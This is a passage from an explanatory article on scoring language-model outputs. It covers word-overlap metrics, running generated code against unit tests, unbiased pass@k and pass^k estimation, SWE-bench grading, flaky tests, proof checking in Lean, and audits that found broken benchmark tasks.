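# Evaluating language models on open-ended tasks: running their code, model judges and intelligence benchmarks

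## Scoring answers that have no single correct wording

A language model is a program that takes a written request, called a prompt, and replies with text, such as an answer, a summary, a letter or software. Developers, researchers and buyers evaluate these models by giving them tasks and scoring their replies. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the replies.

Scoring is easy when someone can write down the right answer beforehand. If the question is what year the Berlin Wall fell, a short script can compare the output with a stored reference answer, "1989". But people often ask language models for things like a cover letter, a summary of a court ruling or a working program, which can be good in too many ways to list in advance. Evaluators then run the output if it is code, ask another language model to rate it, or rely on the evaluated model's existing benchmark scores.

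### Closed and open-ended tasks

A closed task, such as a multiple-choice question, has a fixed answer or a fixed list of options with the right one marked. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines open-ended evaluations as those with many possible correct responses, typically because the subject does not divide into discrete tasks or because objective grading criteria are hard to write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected real requests to a chatbot and counted as open-ended those that allow a wide range of plausible answers with no single ground truth, such as "Write a metaphor about time".

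These definitions don't distinguish between tasks that allow many wordings and tasks that lack an objective check. Writing a metaphor about time fits both descriptions. Writing a computer program fits only the first, because thousands of different programs would do the job, but anyone can run one to see whether it works. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore classes code generation as a closed task, along with mathematics. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that evaluators can also score free text objectively against verifiable constraints, such as an instruction to use a certain keyword at least three times.

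Here a task is "open-ended", in the broader sense, if it has no single reference answer to compare the output with. This includes coding tasks. Whether the output can be checked is a separate question, and the answer determines which grader will work.

### What matching and word overlap miss

Suppose a user sends a model this request: "Write a Python function, merge_ranges, that merges overlapping date ranges, and explain how it works." Given 1–5 March, 4–9 March and 12–15 March, the function should return 1–9 March and 12–15 March. One correct program sorts the ranges by start date and walks through them, stretching the current range whenever the next one begins before it ends:

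```python
def merge_ranges(ranges):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

Another splits every range into an opening and a closing, puts all of these in date order, and keeps count of how many ranges are open. Whenever the count falls back to zero, a merged range is complete:

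```python
def merge_ranges(periods):
    events = [(p[0], 0) for p in periods] + [(p[1], 1) for p in periods]
    active, result = 0, []
    for day, is_end in sorted(events):
        if is_end:
            active -= 1
            if active == 0:
                result.append([first, day])
        else:
            if active == 0:
                first = day
            active += 1
    return result
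```

Both return the same result for any list of valid ranges. They share only the function's name and words built into Python: def, for, in, sorted, if, else, append and return.

Exact match, which accepts an output only if it is identical to the reference answer, would reject the second program if the evaluator had stored the first. It would reject even the first program if the model had renamed a variable. Exact match can also reject correct short answers. *A-VERT* (2025) points out that a correct answer may always differ from the one the benchmark's designer had in mind. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

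Softer scores give partial credit for shared words. The best known are BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation, and ROUGE, which they use mostly for summaries. BLEU looks at the word sequences in the output and asks what share of them also occur in the reference. The formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N}\log p_n\right)$$

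Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and N is usually 4. A repeated sequence counts only as many times as it appears in the reference, so an output consisting of "the" thirteen times would score low. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. The exponential of the averaged logarithms is a geometric mean, so the whole score is zero if any of the shares is zero. ROUGE in its simplest form is instead the share of the reference's words that appear in the output.

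The explanation half of the request shows what goes wrong. The table scores two candidate sentences against a reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Explanation | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "The function sorts the ranges by start date and joins ranges that overlap." | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "It puts the periods in chronological order, then combines any that share a day." | Yes | 0.00 | 0.15 |
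| "The function sorts the ranges by end date and joins ranges that overlap." | No | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The good paraphrase shares the words "the" and "that" with the reference but no pair of neighbouring words, so its BLEU score is zero. The last sentence differs from the reference by one word. It matches on 12 of 13 single words, 10 of 12 pairs, 8 of 11 triples and 6 of 10 four-word sequences, and the geometric mean of those shares is 0.76. But that one word makes the sentence wrong. If the first program sorted by end date, it would take 4–5 March before 1–9 March and return 4–9 March, losing three days.

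*FOLBench* (2026) describes this weakness in general terms: scores that match strings against a human reference do poorly on equivalent phrasing, contradictions, and small structural changes that alter the meaning. Extra reference answers help somewhat, because a good output then has more chances to resemble one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* accordingly recommends BLEU only where several diverse references exist and good outputs vary little. Translation often meets these conditions, but an explanation of a sorting routine does not. Code is even harder to score this way, because the space of programs that do the same thing as a reference solution is "large and complex" (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*).

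### Three ways to do without a reference answer

The user's request has a part that runs and a part that only a reader can assess, and evaluators treat them differently.

Evaluators can run the function with unit tests, short pieces of code that call it with chosen inputs and compare what it returns with the right results. One test might give it the three March ranges above and check that it returns two ranges. Both of the programs shown would pass, as would any other correct program, however it was written. Chen and colleagues call the property that these tests check functional correctness, and they argue for it partly because human programmers already judge code this way. The evaluator still needs fixed answers, but only the right results for particular inputs, which are easier to store than the right program. When a model makes several attempts at each problem, evaluators often report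 pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test.

The tests don't check the explanation, which could be muddled or false even if the function works. To score it, the evaluator can use a model judge, a language model prompted to rate the output. The judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rubric for this request might award two points to an explanation that says why the sorting has to come first, one point to an explanation that only mentions the sorting, and none to an explanation that gets it wrong. According to Anthropic's guide, coding evaluations typically combine the two methods, using unit tests for correctness and a model with a rubric for overall quality. Anthropic also notes that code-based graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but reject valid answers in forms their designer did not foresee. A model judge can grade free-form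 text, but it costs more, may give a different verdict on the next run, and needs calibration against human graders.

The remaining method is to look up how several models scored on well-known benchmarks, send the request to the one with the best scores, and trust its output without checking it.

Running the code and rating the explanation both evaluate this particular output. A benchmark score evaluates the model on other problems, and the user infers from it that this output is probably good. Suppose the model answers 90% of a benchmark's programming problems correctly. If the date-range request is similar to those problems and about as hard, 90% is a fair estimate of the chance that the function works. But nobody has tested this function, and the benchmark score would be the same if it were broken.

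Inferring from a benchmark how a model will do in a single case takes three steps. The first goes from the benchmark's questions to an ability, such as "programming". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an ability a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that evaluators can't measure directly, as they could a person's height, and have to estimate from indicators. The second step goes from the ability to tasks outside the benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency, treats "generalized accuracy" as something evaluators estimate from benchmark results with a statistical model. The third step goes from the average over many tasks to the single case.

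Still, a buyer has to choose a model before there is any output to evaluate, and of these methods only benchmarks provide scores by then.

### How fixed answers come back

Most general benchmarks avoid the hard problem of scoring open-ended work on a large scale. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In one of their examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is exact match on the final answer. Exact match was also the most common metric in the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

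Convenience explains much of this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can readily score instead of what they wanted to know about. The user with the date ranges wants a clear explanation, but a model may have earned its high score by picking the right letter from four options. That score doesn't show how far the skill carries over to explaining code.

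### Terms for what can go wrong

Scores are reliable if the same work gets the same score from a second grader, or from the same grader on another day. If a model judge gives the explanation 4 out of 5 in the morning and 2 out of 5 in the afternoon, its scores are unreliable. Vague tasks also make scores unreliable. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict. The date-range request does not meet that standard because it leaves open whether 1–5 March and 6–9 March, which touch but share no day, should become one range.

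Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users think it measures. For example, a script that grades explanations by counting their words is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear. When the target is an abstract ability, as with most benchmarks, the usual term is construct validity. External validity is the degree to which results from test conditions hold in ordinary use.

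A false pass is a wrong output that the grader accepts. If every test lists its ranges in date order, a function that doesn't sort them will pass every test but fail when a user's ranges are out of order. A false fail is a right output that the grader rejects. For example, a function might return each merged range in round brackets where the tests use square ones. Python treats the two as unequal, even though the request never mentioned brackets. Model judges make both kinds of error. A judge may accept a fluent explanation that is false, or mark down a correct one for being blunt.

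Contamination is the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data. Merging overlapping ranges is a common programming exercise, so a model may well have seen it solved many times. Chen and colleagues wrote their own test problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, where programmers publish code, and more than ten public collections there held solutions to problems from a single contest site, Codeforces. Contamination makes benchmark scores less informative, because solving a memorised problem is poor evidence that a model can solve a new one, though it does not harm a user who only wants a working function.

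A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. On a test of 200 questions, models scoring 97% and 95% are four questions apart, and chance alone could produce a gap nearly twice as large. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. When only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. If five models all score about 30%, the test may be noisy or faulty, or it may still separate the next generation of models.

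## Functional correctness: running the code against tests

Evaluators check a program's functional correctness by running it on a few chosen inputs, since nobody can try every possible input. They accept the program if every result is right.

### From prompt to verdict

Many coding evaluations follow the procedure of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote by hand and published in 2021. Each prompt contains the opening lines of a function, which give its name, its inputs and a docstring (a plain-English description of what the function should do). In one of the easiest problems, the function is incr_list, which adds 1 to every number in a list, and the docstring includes two worked examples. The model writes the rest of the function, and the evaluator stops the model when it begins something new, such as a second function.

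Next, the evaluator attaches tests that the model has not seen. HumanEval has 7.7 per problem on average. For the date-range function, with days of the month as plain numbers, they might look like this:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([[1, 5], [4, 9], [12, 15]]) == [[1, 9], [12, 15]]
    assert candidate([[4, 9], [1, 5]]) == [[1, 9]]
    assert candidate([]) == []

check(merge_ranges)
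```

Each "assert" line stops the script with an error if the two sides differ. The script passes if it finishes without an error.

At this point nobody has read the program, and it could delete files or send data over the network. Chen and colleagues therefore ran every program in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to the host machine's files and with nearly all network connections blocked. OpenAI released its script for running HumanEval with the line that executes the programs turned off, so that users have to find it and read a safety warning first. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, adapted the script to start a separate process for each program, move it to a temporary folder, and disable the Python functions that delete files or kill other processes. The code includes a warning that these precautions don't amount to a security sandbox.

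The evaluator also needs a time limit, because a program stuck in an endless loop never returns anything. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds on APPS, a collection of programming-contest problems. *CodeEval* (Brahman and Mahoor, 2026), a benchmark modelled on university programming courses, allows 60 seconds per solution. OpenAI's script records each result as "passed", "failed" or "timed out".

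HumanEval gives credit only to programs that pass every test, so a program that passes nine tests out of ten scores the same as one that passes none. Brahman and Mahoor give partial credit, so passing 7 tests out of 10 scores 0.7. This tells a teacher more about a student's progress, but it can give a useless program a high score. For example, a merge_ranges function that returned its input unchanged would pass every test whose ranges don't overlap. Chen and colleagues rejected partial credit for APPS, where it had been reported only because so few programs passed every test.

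### HumanEval and BLEU

In 2021 most researchers still scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. To find out whether resemblance tracked correctness, Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores against the reference solutions for programs that their model Codex had written for HumanEval. For each problem, they compared the scores of programs that passed the tests with the scores of those that failed. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and programs certain to disagree with the reference on some input often scored higher than programs equivalent to it. A model could therefore improve its BLEU score without writing more working programs.

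Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. Its largest version, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, the earlier general model, solved none. In October 2026, Klu, a software vendor, described HumanEval as saturated and no longer useful for comparing leading models, which developers now test on harder benchmarks. But evaluators still use HumanEval's procedure and the formula that Chen and colleagues worked out for scoring repeated attempts.

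### Estimating pass@k

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt produces a different program each time. Suppose that a program sampled for a certain problem passes all the tests with probability $p$. If the model makes $k$ independent attempts, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and at least one passes with probability

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The evaluator doesn't know $p$, so pass@k has to be estimated. The simplest way is to sample k programs and record a 1 if any of them passes and a 0 otherwise. This is right on average but very noisy. Chen and colleagues sampled more programs than they needed, $n = 200$ for each problem, and counted the number $c$ that passed. They could then calculate what fraction of all possible groups of k programs from the 200 would contain at least one that passed.

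There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k programs from n. The $n-c$ failed programs can form $\binom{n-c}{k}$ groups of k, and these are the only groups without a passing program. The share of groups with at least one pass is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Suppose three of ten attempts at merge_ranges pass, and k is 2. The ten programs form 45 pairs, 21 of which contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.533.

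Putting the observed pass rate, c/n, in place of p gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)², which is 0.51. This "plug-in" estimate is lower because the formula assumes that the first program is put back before the second is drawn, so the same program can be drawn twice. Of the 100 possible ordered pairs, 49 contain no pass, but seven of those 49 are one failed program drawn twice, which is only one attempt. Without the ten pairs that repeat a program, 42 of the remaining 90 contain no pass, which is the same share as 21 of 45.

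A smaller case shows which of the two numbers is right on average. Suppose that p is one half and the evaluator samples only two programs to estimate pass@2. The true value is 1 − (1/2)², or 0.75.

| Programs that pass | Probability | Plug-in | Chen and colleagues' estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Over many repetitions, the plug-in estimate averages 0.625, which is too low. The curve of $(1-p)^k$ is steep when p is small and flattens as p grows, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it.

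The other estimator has no such bias, for any n of at least k. Any group of k programs is itself a set of k independent attempts, so it fails entirely with probability $(1-p)^k$, and averaging over all the groups doesn't change that expectation. Chen and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, so exactly c programs pass with probability $\binom{n}{c}p^c(1-p)^{n-c}$. The share of all-fail groups is then $\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Multiplying the two and cancelling the factorials leaves

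$$(1-p)^k \times \left[\binom{n-k}{c}\,p^c\,(1-p)^{n-k-c}\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the probability of $c$ passes in $n-k$ attempts. These probabilities sum to 1 over all possible values of $c$, so the expected share of all-fail groups is $(1-p)^k$.

The bias matters when people compare models because the plug-in estimate's error shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear better just because its evaluator sampled more programs. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k.

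There is also a practical snag. With n = 200 and k = 100, the number of groups has 59 digits, which invites rounding errors. Evaluators avoid this by rewriting the ratio as a product of ordinary fractions:

$$\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} = \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

For the ten attempts at merge_ranges this is 6/8 × 7/9 × 8/10, or 0.467, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.533 again.

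Evaluators have to compute pass@k for each problem and then average the results. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which a single program from Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts each, the chances of at least one pass are about 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, which average 0.63. Averaging the three pass rates first and then computing pass@10 would give 0.99. Extra attempts help most on problems the model sometimes solves, and much less on those it almost never solves. Across the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred.

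The best temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, also depends on k. For a smaller version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one of a hundred is correct. A pass@100 score measured at a low temperature therefore understates what the model can do.

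### One success or every success

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs works. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose from 100 programs. When they instead chose the program the model had given the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%.

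Even a few tests can help in choosing among a model's programs. On APPS, where each task description includes three example inputs and outputs, the researchers sampled 1,000 programs per problem and discarded those that got the examples wrong. This raised the chance that a program passed the full tests on the introductory problems from 4.1% to 22.8%.

For many uses, one success among several attempts is the wrong thing to measure. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents (models that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a booking database), introduced the opposite measure. It is the probability that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, pass^k equals $p^k$, and the estimator again counts groups:

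$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The three working versions of merge_ranges form three of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.067. The same ten programs score 0.533 or 0.067, depending on whether the user needs one success or two. The plug-in estimate, $(c/n)^k$, is biased upward and gives 0.09 here. Papers don't always use the unbiased form. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, gives both forms.

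The right metric depends on what happens to a failed attempt. A programmer with good tests can discard failures and keep sampling, so pass@k applies, with k set to the number of attempts the programmer is willing to pay for. Someone who asks for a program once and has no way to test it should use pass@1. A company that lets an agent handle refund requests unattended should use pass^k, because each failure reaches a customer.

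The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be large for recent models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data-analysis tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 tasks. It succeeded at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%. On 11 tasks, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

Both estimators assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if each attempt leaves the outside world unchanged for the next. If an agent cancels the wrong booking on its first attempt and nobody restores the database, it faces a different task on its second attempt.

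### SWE-bench and changes to real software

HumanEval consists of short, standalone functions, but professional programmers spend much of their time changing large existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests that kind of work with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a snapshot of the project's code and an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add.

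Suppose the date-range function is part of a calendar application and doesn't sort its input. A user reports that overlapping holidays stay separate if they are entered out of order. A developer adds the missing sort and, as is customary, a test with ranges out of order. That test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so it shows whether a patch has fixed the problem. SWE-bench calls it a fail-to-pass test. The application also has older tests, such as those for exporting holidays or displaying a month. They passed before the fix and should still pass after it, so they are pass-to-pass tests.

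Jimenez and colleagues used this comparison to select their tasks. They began with about 90,000 changes that developers had submitted to the 12 projects, and kept those that resolved an issue and altered the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each developer's fix, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks where the run before the fix produced errors about missing names. Those errors suggest that the tests use a name the developer invented in the fix, which a model could hardly guess.

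To grade a model's patch, the evaluator restores the old version of the project, installs it, adds the developer's tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch can't be applied, a script tries once to repair its formatting, and if it fails again, the patch scores zero. The task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the results counts as failed, so a patch can't succeed by preventing a test from running. Tests that failed both before and after the developer's fix don't count.

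The typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks the monthly display scores zero. The model doesn't have to fix the bug the way the developer did. It may edit different files or write much less code.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. Researchers have since built many variants of the benchmark. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys them. SWE-bench Verified has more reliable tasks, SWE-bench Multimodal adds issues that involve images, and SWE-bench Pro has longer and harder tasks.

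### Strengths of grading by execution

Code can pass tests regardless of its style, even if it uses a method the test writer never thought of. This matters more as models improve, because a grader that accepted only familiar solutions would penalise new ones.

Running tests is also fast. In the example that OpenAI publishes with its HumanEval script, one run tests 32,800 programs, or 200 for each problem, in about 16 minutes. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 500 hours. Running a program again also normally produces the same result, whereas a human reader may grow tired or change their mind.

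### When the same program gets different verdicts

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), a study of software energy use, reports that the tests for one version of a project called Maker failed in 5 of 30 runs, with no change to the code. Only 7 of the 2,162 versions in the study behaved like this. But when a patch must pass every test, small risks add up. If each of the 52 tests in a typical SWE-bench task failed by accident once in a thousand runs, a correct patch would be rejected about 5% of the time.

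Some of the variation comes from randomness in the program. A Python "set" has no fixed order, so a program that prints a set of words may list them differently each time it runs. A test that expects a particular order will then pass only on some runs. When Chen and colleagues collected practice problems for training Codex-S, they ran their checks several times and removed the problems whose results changed, including those where one run affected the next.

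Timing is another cause, because a program that needs 2.9 seconds on an idle computer may exceed a three-second limit on a busy one. Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems in APPS within the time limit when it had 1,000 attempts at each. The figure would have been 7.9% if Chen and colleagues had also accepted programs that failed no test but ran out of time on some. OpenAI also warns that correct programs may fail if the computer running HumanEval is short of memory.

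Limits matter even more for agents, which install software and run their own tests before submitting anything. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, on several hardware configurations. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources. Anthropic concludes that two agents with different time limits and resources "aren't taking the same test". In response, Terminal-Bench's developers first ran the tasks for version 4.0 with far more time and memory than they needed, then chose limits that don't affect the scores.

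Finally, a program depends on other people's software, which changes. If a library renames a function, a patch that worked in March may crash in June. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) lists this drift among the defects that benchmarks for agents accumulate, along with overly prescriptive instructions and tests that specify too little. The usual remedy is a container, which holds fixed versions of everything the program needs. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), SWE-bench's official grading service uses containers so that every patch runs under identical conditions.

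A container can't remove randomness that is part of the program or its tests, so tests can still be flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) found that a test's code often doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the test is flaky, because flakiness also depends on where the test runs. An evaluator who suspects a flaky test is better off running the reference solution against it, say, 30 times, since any failure means the test is at fault.

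### Proof checkers

The strictest check of this kind is a proof checker. Unit tests cover only the inputs that someone chose, but a proof covers every case of the statement it proves. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its software checks them. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It had 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several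 independent checkers had accepted the proof. Lean can certify only the statement that someone has formalized, so a person who understands the mathematics still has to confirm that it is the intended one. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a formal statement can be wrong. It gives a plausible Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that, of 290 results OpenAI had published with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state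 the paper's main theorem.

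## What passing the tests does and does not show

A program can pass its tests and still be incorrect or not useful, although people often treat a coding score as a measure of useful work. The tests may check too little or check the wrong thing, just as a Lean proof may prove the wrong statement. Even a correct program may be too slow to use, or so untidy that nobody wants to maintain it.

### More tests, lower scores

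Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution sorted the common elements, but its last line turned the result into an unordered set. It still passed because Python happens to list a set in ascending order for the small numbers in HumanEval's tests, such as 2, 3 and 4. If both lists contain 6, 8 and 1, the solution returns them out of order.

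Liu, Xia and colleagues caught this error with EvalPlus, their tool for adding tests to a benchmark (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023). EvalPlus gives ChatGPT a problem's reference solution and some existing test inputs, and prompts it for harder ones. It then generates about 1,000 more by making small changes to the 30 or so inputs ChatGPT returns, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It runs the reference solution on each input to get the correct output, then compares this with the output of the model's program, a method called differential testing. Some of the generated inputs are invalid, such as a negative number where the problem requires a positive one, so the researchers wrote conditions for 83 of the 164 problems to filter them out.

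"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" reports raising the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger set. Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models, and some rankings changed. ChatGPT had tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beaten Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but it scored below both on the larger set.

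Most of the added tests turned out to be unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues cut the set to about 16 tests per problem, GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. The choice of tests mattered more than the number. With just enough tests to reach the same branches of the code as the full set, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, almost as high as on the original tests. Tests can run every line of a program without including an input that exposes the mistake. With tests that had caught other models' wrong programs, GPT-4 scored 78.7%.

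Differential testing also depends on correct reference solutions, and 18 of HumanEval's were faulty. Five mishandled cases such as an empty list, three were too slow, and ten had the wrong logic. One of these, a function for checking dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote the solutions. Evaluators still use the larger test sets, for example in *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how well models refine code over several rounds of conversation.

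### Wrong patches on SWE-bench

Developers wrote the tests in SWE-bench to check their own fixes, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. OpenAI and a team of engineers had selected these in 2024 from 1,699 they reviewed, looking for fair tests and clear descriptions. The SWE-ABS software first has a language model write tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never run. It then has a model write subtly wrong patches that still pass, and adds tests that catch them.

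The researchers collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 leading agents. About one in five of the patches (2,184) failed the new tests. The top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place. One task, from the web framework Django, required sending a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other kinds of value to text.

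A lower score after tests are added doesn't prove that the original tests were too lenient. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that adding tests can only reduce the number of existing patches that pass, whether or not the new tests are fair. They note that before running their main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found new tests that depended on details of the developer's own patch in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them.

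Wu and colleagues also describe PatchDiff, a study of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. When its researchers ran all the tests the projects' developers had written, 68 patches failed. They then compared each patch with the developer's fix on generated inputs and found that 260 behaved differently. They inspected 77 of those, judging 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't tell for the other 51. More tests won't settle such cases if nobody has decided what the program should do, for example when two date ranges touch but don't overlap.

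Some false passes come from errors in the script that reads the test results. *UTBoost* (2025) repaired SWE-bench's script and added tests, which exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches on Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, an overlapping set of 300 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that repairing the script alone changed the verdict on 79 patches on Verified and 64 on Lite. The corrections changed 24% of the positions on the Verified leaderboard and 41% on the Lite leaderboard.

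Agents often write their own tests as they work, and passing those is weaker evidence that the code is correct. A model that misreads a request can make the same mistake in the program and in the test. Wu and colleagues report that of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed automatically generated tests, 50 (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. After the models revised their patches in response to the generated tests, the shares rose to 25% and 36%.

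### OpenAI's audits

Tests also reject correct programs. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

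In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, users of the Python tool pylint had asked for its diagrams to show type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the developer chose and the request never mentions, so a patch that uses any other name fails before the tests start. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to screen out hidden names like this when they built SWE-bench. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs together, but the task describes only one of them and the tests cover all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

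The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. If none of them were solvable, a perfect model would score 83.6%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%. A model could still score higher than 83.6%, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by what it had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

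Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, with more detailed instructions than Verified's. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark after a similar audit. OpenAI published it on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI had reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

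OpenAI distinguishes four kinds of flaw. Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the instructions don't mention. Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the tests check and a model couldn't reasonably infer. Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions call for one space but the hidden test expects two. Low-coverage tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes, whereas the other three flaws mostly cause correct solutions to fail.

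The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so even if the model solved every sound task, it also passed broken tasks that make up at least 10.3% of the total. That share is higher if it failed any sound tasks. The table gives the same calculation for each of OpenAI's counts.

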